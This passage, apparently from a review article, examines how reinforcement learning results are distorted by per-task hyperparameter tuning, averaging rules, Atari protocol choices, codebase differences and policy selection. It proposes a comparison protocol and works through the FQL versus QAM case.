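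As another alternative, Lim and colleagues split Atari 100k into the 13 games where the four earlier agents were strongest and the 13 where they were weakest, then take the harmonic mean of the two group averages. Group averages of 0.1 and 11 give 0.20, while 0.2 and 10 give 0.39, although the first pair has the higher ordinary mean. This rewards progress on the weak half, but the split depends on which agents are used to define it, and Boxing can still dominate its own group's average. Their own new agent also comes first on this measure.

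The interquartile mean (IQM) is a better single number than the mean for Atari, where scores are unbounded, but the mean is safer for success rates. Agarwal and colleagues suggest reporting the IQM with the optimality gap or the mean of the worst quarter of runs, to show progress on the hardest tasks.

### No averaging rule corrects unequal tuning

All of these rules summarise scores on individual tasks. If one method was tuned for each task and its rival was not, the comparison is unfair whichever rule is used.

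On Atari 100k, SUNRISE, a method that builds on DER, reported the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues did the same for DER with a dummy hyperparameter that does nothing, so its eight settings differed only by chance. Picking the best of them for each game was enough to explain much of SUNRISE's published lead over DER. By the selection-bias formula, the best of eight equal settings with three runs each overstates the truth by about 0.8 standard deviations on every game. Discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging doesn't remove this bias, because the middle games have it too.

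Robust averages can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on nine tasks and 20 on the tenth, and per-task tuning adds 0.1 to each of the nine lower scores. The mean rises from 2.45 to 2.54, or 4%, while the interquartile mean (IQM) and the median rise from 0.5 to 0.6, or 20%. The outlier distorts the mean, but it also masks most of the unfair gain. A bootstrap interval doesn't correct for this because it leaves out the hyperparameter search. Omi and colleagues list the metric, the data and the tuning budget as separate factors that can change which method appears to win.

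### What a paper has to print for each task

Readers can spot these problems only in results for individual tasks. The table continues the ten-task example and adds a column of invented scores for the tuned settings on new seeds.

| | Best fixed setting | Tuned per task, tuning runs | Tuned per task, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 to 9, each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task 10 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
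| Mean | 2.45 | 3.45 | 2.85 |

The mean rose by 1.00 in the tuning runs. Selection bias accounts for 0.60 of that and real improvement for 0.40, and both come from task 10. To let readers make this calculation for every method, a paper needs to publish:

- the raw return of each run on each task, with the random and reference scores, so that anyone can apply another normaliser or averaging rule;
- the hyperparameter setting behind each score, which shows whether it changes from task to task;
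- the number of settings tried on each task, the runs per setting, and whether the printed scores come from new seeds;
- the scores of the best fixed setting on the same tasks.

Yang and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation for every environment. Readers can detect the collapsed seeds from these, since on one maze the standard deviation is larger than the mean, but they cannot recompute the interquartile mean. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues released all 100 runs per game and asked other groups to do the same.

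## What else in the evaluation protocol changes the number?

Even when groups use the same hyperparameter settings, seeds and averaging rules, they may set different rules for the task, evaluate the agent at different times, or run different code. Some of these choices change a score by more than the difference between two published methods.

### The rules of an Atari game

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the emulator starts each game in the same state. The same actions therefore always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising button presses without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores every sequence it has tried and replays the best one with occasional random changes. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

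Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the emulator ignore the agent's new choice and repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 at every frame. A new action arrives k frames late with probability 0.75 × 0.25^k, and the average delay is a third of a frame. That is enough to ruin a memorised sequence but hardly affects an agent that reacts to the screen. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames.

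| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other ways of adding randomness work less well. Some papers make the agent wait for a random number of frames at the start, which changes nothing in Freeway and leaves the rest of every game predictable. Others start the agent from a random point in a human's game. An agent that starts late in a game of Pong can't score the full 21 points, so scores from different starting points are not comparable.

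Papers also disagree about when an episode ends in the many games that give the player several lives. DQN's developers ended each training episode at the first lost life, which can teach the agent to avoid dying, but they tested it on whole games. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal, partly because the life counter is game-specific information. Some later agents keep playing after a lost life but still record it as an ending in their stored experience. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested this on three games and called such results invalid for comparison with other results.

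Machado and colleagues proposed a convention, now cited by most careful Atari papers, that combines sticky actions and the game-over signal with all 18 joystick actions in every game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained Rainbow under these rules and normalised its scores by human world records. Its median fell from 4.20% of the record to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both follow the same rules. The rules may not explain all of it, because the new scores also came from different code, mostly from one run per game, and from averages during training instead of the best policy found.

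The time limit matters too. In easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so its score grows in proportion to the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. Toromanoff and colleagues scored the same Rainbow agents under three limits:

| Limit per episode | Median, % of record | Mean, % of record | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35 | 14.86 | 0 |
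| 30 minutes | 2.61 | 17.09 | 1 |
| None | 2.83 | 24.54 | 3 |

A limit on episode length also hides differences between good agents, since several reach the same maximum score on Atlantis and Video Pinball. Toromanoff and colleagues suspect that the highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815 for PPO, is an error, because no agent could earn that much in 30 minutes. They recommend removing the limit but ending an episode after five minutes without reward, because a bug can make BattleZone run forever.

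### Frames, steps and skipped frames

The first Atari benchmark trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. Better agents survive longer, so they also received more training data. Most papers now fix the number of frames instead, usually at 200 million, or about 38 days of play. More frames usually raise the score, but the effect varies by game. In Machado and colleagues' tests, DQN's score on Beam Rider rose from 694 at 10 million frames to 5,701 at 200 million, while on Asterix it peaked at 3,423 around 100 million and then fell to 2,867. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports the MEME agent's scores with sticky actions at 200 million and one billion frames. The longer run scored seven times as much on Bank Heist and slightly less on Breakout.

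With the usual Atari frame skip of four (the action repeat described earlier), 200 million frames are only 50 million decisions. "Steps" in a paper may refer to either, and confusing them gives one method four times as much data. Frame skipping also changes how hard the task is. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) found that skipping every other frame improved scores on two of five simulated robots. Machado and colleagues complain that papers report frame skipping inconsistently.

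### Task versions in copied tables

Retraining a baseline on all 61 Atari games takes about a year on one GPU, by Toromanoff and colleagues' estimate, so researchers often copy its scores from an earlier paper. Those scores were measured under the earlier paper's evaluation settings, which the new table may not state. The table can therefore compare scores measured with a 30-minute limit and no sticky actions to scores measured with a 5-minute limit and sticky actions. The emulator's library has also changed. Some versions offer a different set of useful actions for the same game, which caused one failure to reproduce a Breakout result.

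Robot tasks have the same problem. Henderson and colleagues used version 1 of Hopper, while later work often uses version 2 or higher. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that some robots behave slightly differently under different versions of the physics engine, even when the task's name stays the same. The move from D4RL to Minari, described earlier, is a larger change of this kind.

### Which moment of training to report

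The different ways of reducing a learning curve to one number can reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods are tested five times during training:

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 600 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 300 |
| Method Y | 100 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 800 |

X has the higher best score (900 against 800) and the higher average over training (720 against 480), which is proportional to the area under the learning curve. Y has the higher final score (800 against 300). Machado and colleagues saw a similar disagreement between measures in the game Centipede, where Sarsa(λ) learned quickly and then collapsed, while DQN peaked much lower but kept more of its peak score. Sarsa(λ) looked much better by area under the curve.

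They recommend averaging the last 100 episodes played during training, with no separate test, because they want agents to perform well while learning. That average includes the agent's exploratory actions. A separate test can switch exploration off, but this does not always raise the score. On Atari, agents that occasionally take a random action tend to do better than agents that never do. For robots, a policy that samples its actions around a mean may do better if it takes the mean instead, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends switching the noise off only where that suits the policy. Henderson and colleagues found a different problem in one DDPG program, which played only part of a test episode after each round of training, so a single episode was spread over several policies. They replaced this with ten complete episodes of one policy.

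Reporting the return of the best policy instead of the last one raises the reported score. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with a popular codebase and got an average return of 3,576 but a maximum of 5,197, 45% more. On Hopper the maximum was 60% higher. Several of the papers they reviewed gave only the maximum, and others only the average.

Some of that gain is real, because the better policy did exist, and some is selection bias. If 50 equally good policies each play ten test episodes, and episode scores have standard deviation σ, the best policy's average overstates its true average by about 2.25 × σ/√10, or 0.7σ. As with tuned settings, testing the selected policy again on new episodes removes this bias.

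Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues studied how well the usual rules find the best policy. For their October 2026 paper, *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven control tasks and tested every policy along the way on 500 episodes to learn its true quality. They then compared three rules that popular software libraries use, often without the user noticing:

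- keep the last policy, the default in the library Stable Baselines3;
- keep the policy with the best recent training episodes, as Sample Factory and RL Games do;
- pause training now and then, play a few extra test episodes, and keep the policy with the best result.

The third rule chose a better policy than either of the others in about 66% of comparisons, and about 8% were ties. Its advantage grew with how far a run's performance had fallen from its peak. After large drops, it beat the last policy whenever the two rules disagreed. The second rule was hardly better than the first, probably because it is based on the same episodes the algorithm has just learned from.

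A poor rule for choosing which policy to report often lowered performance only slightly. Echevarrieta and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between the worst and best policies each rule recovered. Reporting the last policy recovered a median of more than 75% in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training phase, and the exception was early in the training of Ant. They tested only PPO, and they chose the number of extra episodes using the same tasks on which they report results. Those episodes also used about 20% as much data as training, which a fair comparison should count in the data budget. Two groups that run PPO from different libraries may report different policies without having decided to.

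### How many test episodes

A trained agent's score varies between plays of the same game. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms with ten seeds on each of five Atari games, then had every trained agent play 100 games. PPO's scores on Breakout covered nearly the whole range available in the first level. Their mean was 209 with a standard error of 3.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 100 if it pools all 1,000 games. On Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm fell into two clusters, and few games ended near the mean of 2,425, which lay between them. The games did not use sticky actions, so the variation presumably came mostly from the agents' own random choices.

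If single games vary by about 100, an average over ten games has a standard error of about 32, or 15% of the Breakout mean. With 100 games it falls to 10. Test episodes are cheap compared with training, but they cannot replace seeds. With n runs and m test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

σ_run²/n + σ_episode²/(n × m),

where σ_run is the spread between trained agents and σ_episode is the spread between games of one agent. Take five runs, σ_run = 50 and σ_episode = 100. The standard error is 50 with one test episode per run, 26 with ten and 23 with 100. Beyond that it barely moves, because the remaining error comes from having only five agents. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores for a few seeds.

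The rule for ending an episode also affects this spread. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests ready-made vision-language models instead of training agents, stops every game after 30 seconds. Under the old rule of playing until game over, cautious and reckless models played for different lengths of time, and each model's scores varied more from run to run.

### The same algorithm in different code

Henderson and colleagues ran two algorithms from three codebases each, with the same network sizes and listed hyperparameters, five seeds and two million steps.

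| Algorithm and codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah in the same study. It led TRPO by 262 points when TRPO was run from its original code, and by 1,996 when it was run from OpenAI Baselines. The codebases differed in design, since rllab's TRPO predicted rewards with a linear model and the others used a network, but readers can't see such differences in a results table.

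A later, larger test, *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three of them beat the human score in half of their runs, and the other two in under 15%. When Hundal and colleagues repeated a published study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the three outcomes they checked reversed. They also found 23 papers that had treated implementations as interchangeable. In a smaller test of DQN, one easily missed cause of the differences was that Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, while Google's Dopamine library waits until much later.

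### How much of PPO's gain over TRPO came from code

PPO's main change to its predecessor, TRPO, is clipping, which limits large updates. PPO's standard code also contains nine additions that the original paper mentions briefly or not at all. These include rescaling and clipping rewards, standardising observations, lowering the learning rate over time and setting the initial weights in a special way. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, separated the effects of clipping and the additions by running both algorithms with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each result.

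| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the additions, PPO's lead is −56, 99 and 88. When both have them, it is 242, 47 and −224. By either comparison, the additions account for more than half of the original lead on all three tasks.

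In comparing TRPO and PPO, Engstrom and colleagues searched for hyperparameters separately on each task. For TRPO they also searched over which additions to use, while PPO kept the standard ones, so TRPO's win on Humanoid may be partly due to the wider search. They also tested PPO with the additions but without clipping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this version as indistinguishable from full PPO, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867, which is 13% less than full PPO, and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

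### More than fifty choices

Andrychowicz and colleagues built one program in which a user can switch more than 50 such choices, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Varying everything at once gave almost no working agents, so they randomly varied one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest at good values. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a user could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

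Initialising the policy's last layer with weights 100 times smaller, which keeps the first actions close to zero whatever the agent observes, raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. This was one of the largest effects, yet papers hardly ever mention how they initialise that layer. Rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d. Clipping the critic's updates, one of PPO's nine standard additions, lowered scores. Normalising advantages per minibatch made little difference, although it helped PPO in the experiments of Adkins and colleagues.

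Studies also disagree about which details matter. An episode can end because the robot falls and can earn no more reward, or because time runs out even though more reward was available. If the code treats both endings the same way, the critic learns to predict no future reward near the time limit. The economics survey calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that handling the two endings differently had no visible effect on their robots, probably because the limit of 1,000 steps was long.

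All of these details act as hyperparameters, but papers leave most of them out. Adkins and colleagues counted 24 hyperparameters for PPO, while Andrychowicz and colleagues varied more than twice as many choices in their program, though some of these belong to related algorithms. A search over the values a paper lists finds the highest score for one fixed set of unlisted values, and a baseline from another codebase has a different set. The reported lead then mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the unlisted values, and tuning the listed values more thoroughly for both methods does not separate the two. The unlisted values may also be well tuned for only one method, if its developers chose them while watching scores on the same benchmark.

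### What each choice does, and whether papers state it

Few studies count how often papers state these choices. The closest count comes from an applied field. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that only 27 fully defined the task. Benchmark papers can define their task more easily by naming a public one, so this rate may not apply to them. The last column below is therefore a rough judgement based on the practices described above.

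| Choice | Usual effect on the score | Do papers state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | Slightly lower; far lower for agents that memorise | Often |
| Telling the agent about lost lives | Often higher, sometimes lower | Sometimes |
| All 18 Atari actions instead of the useful ones | Probably lower | Sometimes |
| Longer time limit per episode | Higher, most of all in games the agent never loses | Sometimes |
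| More training frames | Usually higher | Usually, but "steps" and "frames" get confused |
| Frame skipping | Depends on the task | Inconsistently |
| Task or simulator version | Either way | Task version often, simulator version less often |
| Best policy instead of the last | Higher | Often unclear |
| Average over training instead of the end | Lower, unless the run collapses late | Usually |
| Exploration switched off in tests | Often higher for robots, sometimes lower on Atari | Sometimes |
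| Few test episodes | Noisier; higher if the paper reports the best result | Often |
| Different codebase | Either way, sometimes by a factor of two or more | Library often, its hidden values rarely |

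## How should two methods be compared, and what can be done with numbers already published?

A comparison should start with who will use the result, because someone who can run hundreds of trials needs a different score from someone who can train only once.

### Which score for which user

A person who wants an agent for one simulated game can try many hyperparameter settings and keep the best. The per-task score suits that user, as long as the search counts toward the resources the method uses. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide by Patterson, Neumann and two colleagues, takes this view of tuning in simulators. Its contrasting example is a data centre's cooling system, where testing even a handful of settings on the live equipment may be unrealistic. The same goes for a robot that breaks when it falls, or a training run that is too expensive to repeat. Users in these situations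 have one attempt, so they need a method that works with a setting chosen in advance.

Even the fixed-setting score is a little optimistic for a user whose own task isn't in the suite. The guide by Patterson and colleagues sketches a closer measure, modelled on cross-validation, that leaves out one task at a time. When they wrote their 2023 draft, they knew of nobody who had tried this, but the transfer test by Kleuker and colleagues now comes close.

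Many users have a new task and time for perhaps 20 tuning trials. For them, a curve of expected score against number of trials is more useful than a single score from either fixed hyperparameters or extensive per-task tuning.

### What each side replies to the other

People who prefer fixed settings object that per-task tuning rewards methods with more settings to search. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, and each setting's true score varies from task to task with standard deviation τ. Picking the best setting for each task raises the average by about 1.16τ for a method with 5 settings and by about 2.04τ for one with 30. Retesting on new seeds doesn't remove this gap, because the gain is real, but it comes from having more options, and a user without the budget to try them won't get it.

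A researcher can tune one method more than the other by accident. In the guide's example, a researcher adds a mechanism with one new hyperparameter to DQN, keeps DQN's usual values for everything else, and tunes the new hyperparameter on each task. The modified version will probably win, and the researcher may credit the mechanism for a gain that came from the tuning.

People who prefer per-task tuning reply that a shared default may favour whoever developed it, as in the MR.Q comparison. Searching for every method's best fixed setting on the same tasks, as the four-step benchmark does, mostly fixes that. The best setting still depends on the mix of tasks, though. A suite with more mazes and fewer robots may favour a different one, and few users need the same learning rate for mazes and robots.

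Both objections remain, so it makes sense to report both scores. This takes little extra compute, because the same tuning runs can determine both choices of hyperparameters.

### A protocol for new comparisons

1. Fix the tasks, the training length and the main measure before any run. Include tasks on which the baseline's developers reported good results, since they probably tuned it well there.
2. Run every method in the same task software with the same options. Defaults are not safe to rely on. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (October 2025), Pablo Samuel Castro points out that the CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 libraries end an Atari episode when the player loses a life, while Gymnasium and Dopamine do not.
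3. Publish the search space of every method, including the baselines, and give each the same number of settings. Put the baseline's published setting among them.
4. Run every setting on every task with seeds reserved for tuning.
5. From those runs, pick each method's best setting on each task and its best single setting over all tasks.
6. Train both choices again on new seeds, and report only the new runs.
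7. Print both averages, the score on each task, and an interval for the difference between the methods. Release the raw returns and the code.

The guide recommends an interval for the difference because two separate intervals can overlap even when the methods differ. Suppose method A scores 0.60 and method B scores 0.50, each with a standard error of 0.035. Their 95% intervals overlap, at 0.53 to 0.67 and 0.43 to 0.57. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.049, so its 95% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.197 and excludes zero. With five baselines, each difference needs a 99% interval to keep the overall error rate near 5%.

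Seeding the simulator separately from the agent lets both methods start from the same positions. The researcher can then compare them run by run, which cancels some of the noise. In deep reinforcement learning the benefit may be small, because runs that start alike soon diverge.

### What the protocol costs

With ten tasks, 30 settings, three tuning runs per setting on each task and 20 test runs per task, tuning one method takes 10 × 30 × 3 = 900 runs and testing its per-task choices takes 10 × 20 = 200, for a total of 1,100. Testing the fixed setting as well adds at most 200 runs, or 18%. The table converts the 1,300 runs into time on one GPU, using run times from studies already described.

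| Kind of run | Time per run | One method | Two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in the CRAX simulator | 13 minutes | 12 days | 23 days |
| Offline training plus online practice, Li and Levine | 3 hours | 163 days | 325 days |
| Rainbow on Atari, 200 million frames | 6 days | 21 years | 43 years |

A group with eight GPUs could do the middle row in about six weeks. Hardly anyone can do the last one.

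The earlier power calculation shows that 20 test runs can reliably detect a gain of about 0.9σ on a single task and 0.3σ on the ten-task average. The protocol is therefore good for comparing methods on their averages but weak for comparing them on individual tasks.

Its other weak point is that three tuning runs per setting are few for choosing a setting on a single task. Ten tuning runs for every setting on every task would take 3,000 runs per method. Rerunning only the five best settings on each task, seven more times each, would add 350 runs and should give much of the same benefit.

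The guide says that groups without the resources for any of this should ask a smaller question, and that limited resources do not justify a flawed experiment. For example, testing one new component on three tasks where it ought to matter takes 270 tuning runs and at most 120 test runs for each version of the algorithm.

Patterson and colleagues also show how much a more careful comparison can change a result. The paper that introduced SAC reported that it performed much better than DDPG on the HalfCheetah robot, with five runs per method. Patterson and colleagues reran the comparison with 30 runs per method. SAC's average was lower than published, but the average of its best five runs was close to the published figure, so lucky seeds may explain the difference. They also found a possible bug in how DDPG's code handled time limits. After they tuned DDPG for HalfCheetah and changed its exploration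 noise, it performed as well as SAC and probably better. SAC kept its published hyperparameters, so the new comparison may be biased towards DDPG.

### Reading two tables side by side

Most readers won't rerun anything. They have two papers with a number in each, and they want to know whether the difference means something. Five checks help:

1. Compare the tasks, datasets, task versions and training lengths, and drop any task that isn't in both papers.
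2. Find out how each number's hyperparameters were chosen: per task, per domain, one setting for everything, or library defaults. Some numbers are copied from an older table, in which case the question applies to that table.
3. Note the tuning budget, meaning settings tried times runs per setting.
4. Note how many seeds there are, whether they are new, and what the "±" means. A standard deviation of 5 over eight seeds corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly ±3.5.
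5. Look for a method that both papers ran themselves. If its scores agree, the protocols are probably close. If they don't, the disagreement gives a rough size for the effect of the protocol.

| What the reader finds | What to do with the difference |
|---|---|
| Same tasks and protocol, same tuning practice, similar budgets, new seeds, and a gap larger than the noise | Read it |
| A mismatch that worked against the winner, or is clearly smaller than the gap | Read it with a caveat |
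| A mismatch that favours the winner and could be as large as the gap | Don't read it |
| Different tasks or data, or no information about tuning | Don't read it |

Unequal tuning can have a large effect. In JumpStart, per-task tuning roughly doubled the scores that offline methods reached at library defaults. Castro gives an example from Atari 100k, where the SimPLe paper reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow, but a later study found that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

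### A real pair: FQL and QAM

*Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduced FQL, an offline method that trains one network to imitate the actions in the dataset and a second, faster network to seek higher predicted reward while staying close to the first. Li and Levine introduced a competing method, QAM, in January 2026. Both teams trained all the methods themselves on 50 OGBench tasks in ten domains and tuned each method separately for each domain. Averaged over the ten domains, FQL scores 44 in its own paper and QAM scores 44 in its own, so a reader who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the methods perform equally well.

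However, the two sets of 50 tasks have only 40 in common. FQL's set includes a football task for a four-legged robot and a single-cube task, where FQL scored 60 and 96. Li and Levine's set has tasks with three and four cubes instead, where FQL scored 3 and 2 in their runs.

| | FQL in its own paper | FQL run by Li and Levine | QAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper's 50 tasks | 44 | 36 | 44 |
| The 40 shared tasks | 35 | 44 | 55 |

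QAM and FQL have the same headline score. On the tasks their papers share, QAM leads by 20 when each method's score comes from its own paper. When one group ran both methods under one protocol, QAM led by 11 on the shared tasks and by 8 on all 50.

The remaining difference comes from the protocol. In the object-moving domains, Li and Levine's agents choose five actions at a time, three of the four shared domains have a different reward, and one has a larger dataset. Every method in their main comparison also trains ten critics. ReBRAC appears in both papers, so its scores give a rough idea of how much the protocol matters. The next table averages the four shared maze domains and the four shared object-moving domains separately.

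| | FQL | ReBRAC | FQL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, *Flow Q-Learning* | 38 | 33 | +5 |
| Mazes, Li and Levine | 38 | 59 | −21 |
| Objects, *Flow Q-Learning* | 33 | 22 | +11 |
| Objects, Li and Levine | 50 | 38 | +12 |

The published scores support FQL's lead on the object tasks, with some caution. The margin is nearly the same in both papers even though all the scores changed, and FQL is ahead in both on three of the four domains. The scores don't establish which method is better on mazes, because FQL's average barely changed while ReBRAC's nearly doubled. The maze experiments used neither the action sequences nor the new reward, so the increase more likely came from the extra critics and a new search for ReBRAC's hyperparameters.

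QAM's lead over FQL in Li and Levine's table is a usable comparison because the two methods had similar tuning budgets and the 12 test seeds were new, though QAM's developers ran both methods. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from a third group, reports the opposite order on two cube tasks from the suite. FQL scored 84 and 35 and QAM scored 75 and 24, with ten seeds and training stopped at 500,000 steps instead of a million. The intervals are around ±10 points and overlap, so these results only hint that the order may depend on training length.

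*Q-Flow* (2026) separates results in the style of the FQL paper, which it calls the standard setting, from results in Li and Levine's style, which it calls the advanced setting. *QPILOTS* (2026) takes all its baseline numbers from Li and Levine's paper and runs only the new methods from scratch, with eight seeds and mostly matching settings for each domain. The new methods' leads over those baselines can be read with the caveat that the code differs. One mismatch is that *QPILOTS* switches off a correction for overoptimistic critics in both humanoid mazes, while Li and Levine describe doing so only in the larger one. *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport* (2026) chooses each method's settings on one tuning task per domain, where Li and Levine used two, so its tables shouldn't be mixed with theirs.

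Sharing raw data would make much of this work unnecessary. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) is a public collection of tracked training runs that researchers can use instead of copying numbers from old tables.

### Should researchers rank methods at all?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that rigorous ranking usually takes too much computation to be the main evidence for an idea. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks about 334,000 times each, treated the results as the truth, and simulated papers with 10 to 1,000 runs. With 100 runs per algorithm and task, the 95% intervals were about 0.15 wide, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. They conclude that bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100 runs are untrustworthy, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more runs unless it wins on nearly every task.

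These numbers probably overstate what an ordinary comparison of two methods needs. The algorithms come from Jordan's 2020 study, where each run draws a new hyperparameter setting, which adds noise that a tuned method doesn't have. The intervals are also wider because they are corrected for 112 algorithm-task pairs. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem on Atari, so it is not limited to this setup.

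Their deeper complaint is that a ranking shows which method worked but not why. They recommend "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. In their survey of 144 non-theory reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% ran benchmarks but only 35% did any scientific testing.

They demonstrate the idea by comparing exploration methods in a small grid world with four rooms and two goals. One method pays the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the other starts episodes in rarely visited places. With 100 runs per method, they measured how far the agent's estimates of future reward were from the best achievable across the whole grid. Changing the starting places improved behaviour over more of the grid, which a final score wouldn't have revealed. None of the methods came close to the optimum. They suspect this is because the learning rate never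 shrinks, which the next experiment could test.

Castro reaches a similar position from experiments on Atari games. He compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of games, with five seeds per game, and their ranking changed dramatically with the subset. He wants papers to tune on some games and evaluate on others, state the discount factor used in training and in scoring, and justify the length of their runs. Above all, he wants them to analyze results game by game, showing where the gains appear, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gains survive a change of hyperparameters. Five seeds per game may be too few for that analysis, though.

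None of these researchers wants to abolish benchmarks. Jordan and colleagues would keep them to check that an idea still works outside a small controlled experiment, and would use fewer runs because this is a weaker claim. According to the guide, old tasks are valuable because people know what good performance on them looks like. On Mountain Car, a simple method without a neural network finds a good policy in a dozen or so episodes, while DQN learns more slowly and settles on a worse one. This result is useful to anyone working on DQN, whichever method performs best elsewhere.

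Castro defends the Atari games in particular, although many researchers think they are exhausted. Professional designers made them for people to enjoy, so no researcher shaped them to suit an algorithm, and reviewers know them well enough to notice odd results. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a study of the Hopper robot task, is more sceptical about what such benchmarks represent.

Someone choosing a method now needs a comparison, which an explanation of how one algorithm explores doesn't provide. Most of what researchers know about per-task tuning, lucky seeds and weak baselines also came from running many methods on shared tasks. Fast simulators are making such comparisons quicker to run. At 13 minutes per run, 100 runs on each of 14 tasks take about 300 GPU-hours per method, an amount of compute many university groups could obtain.
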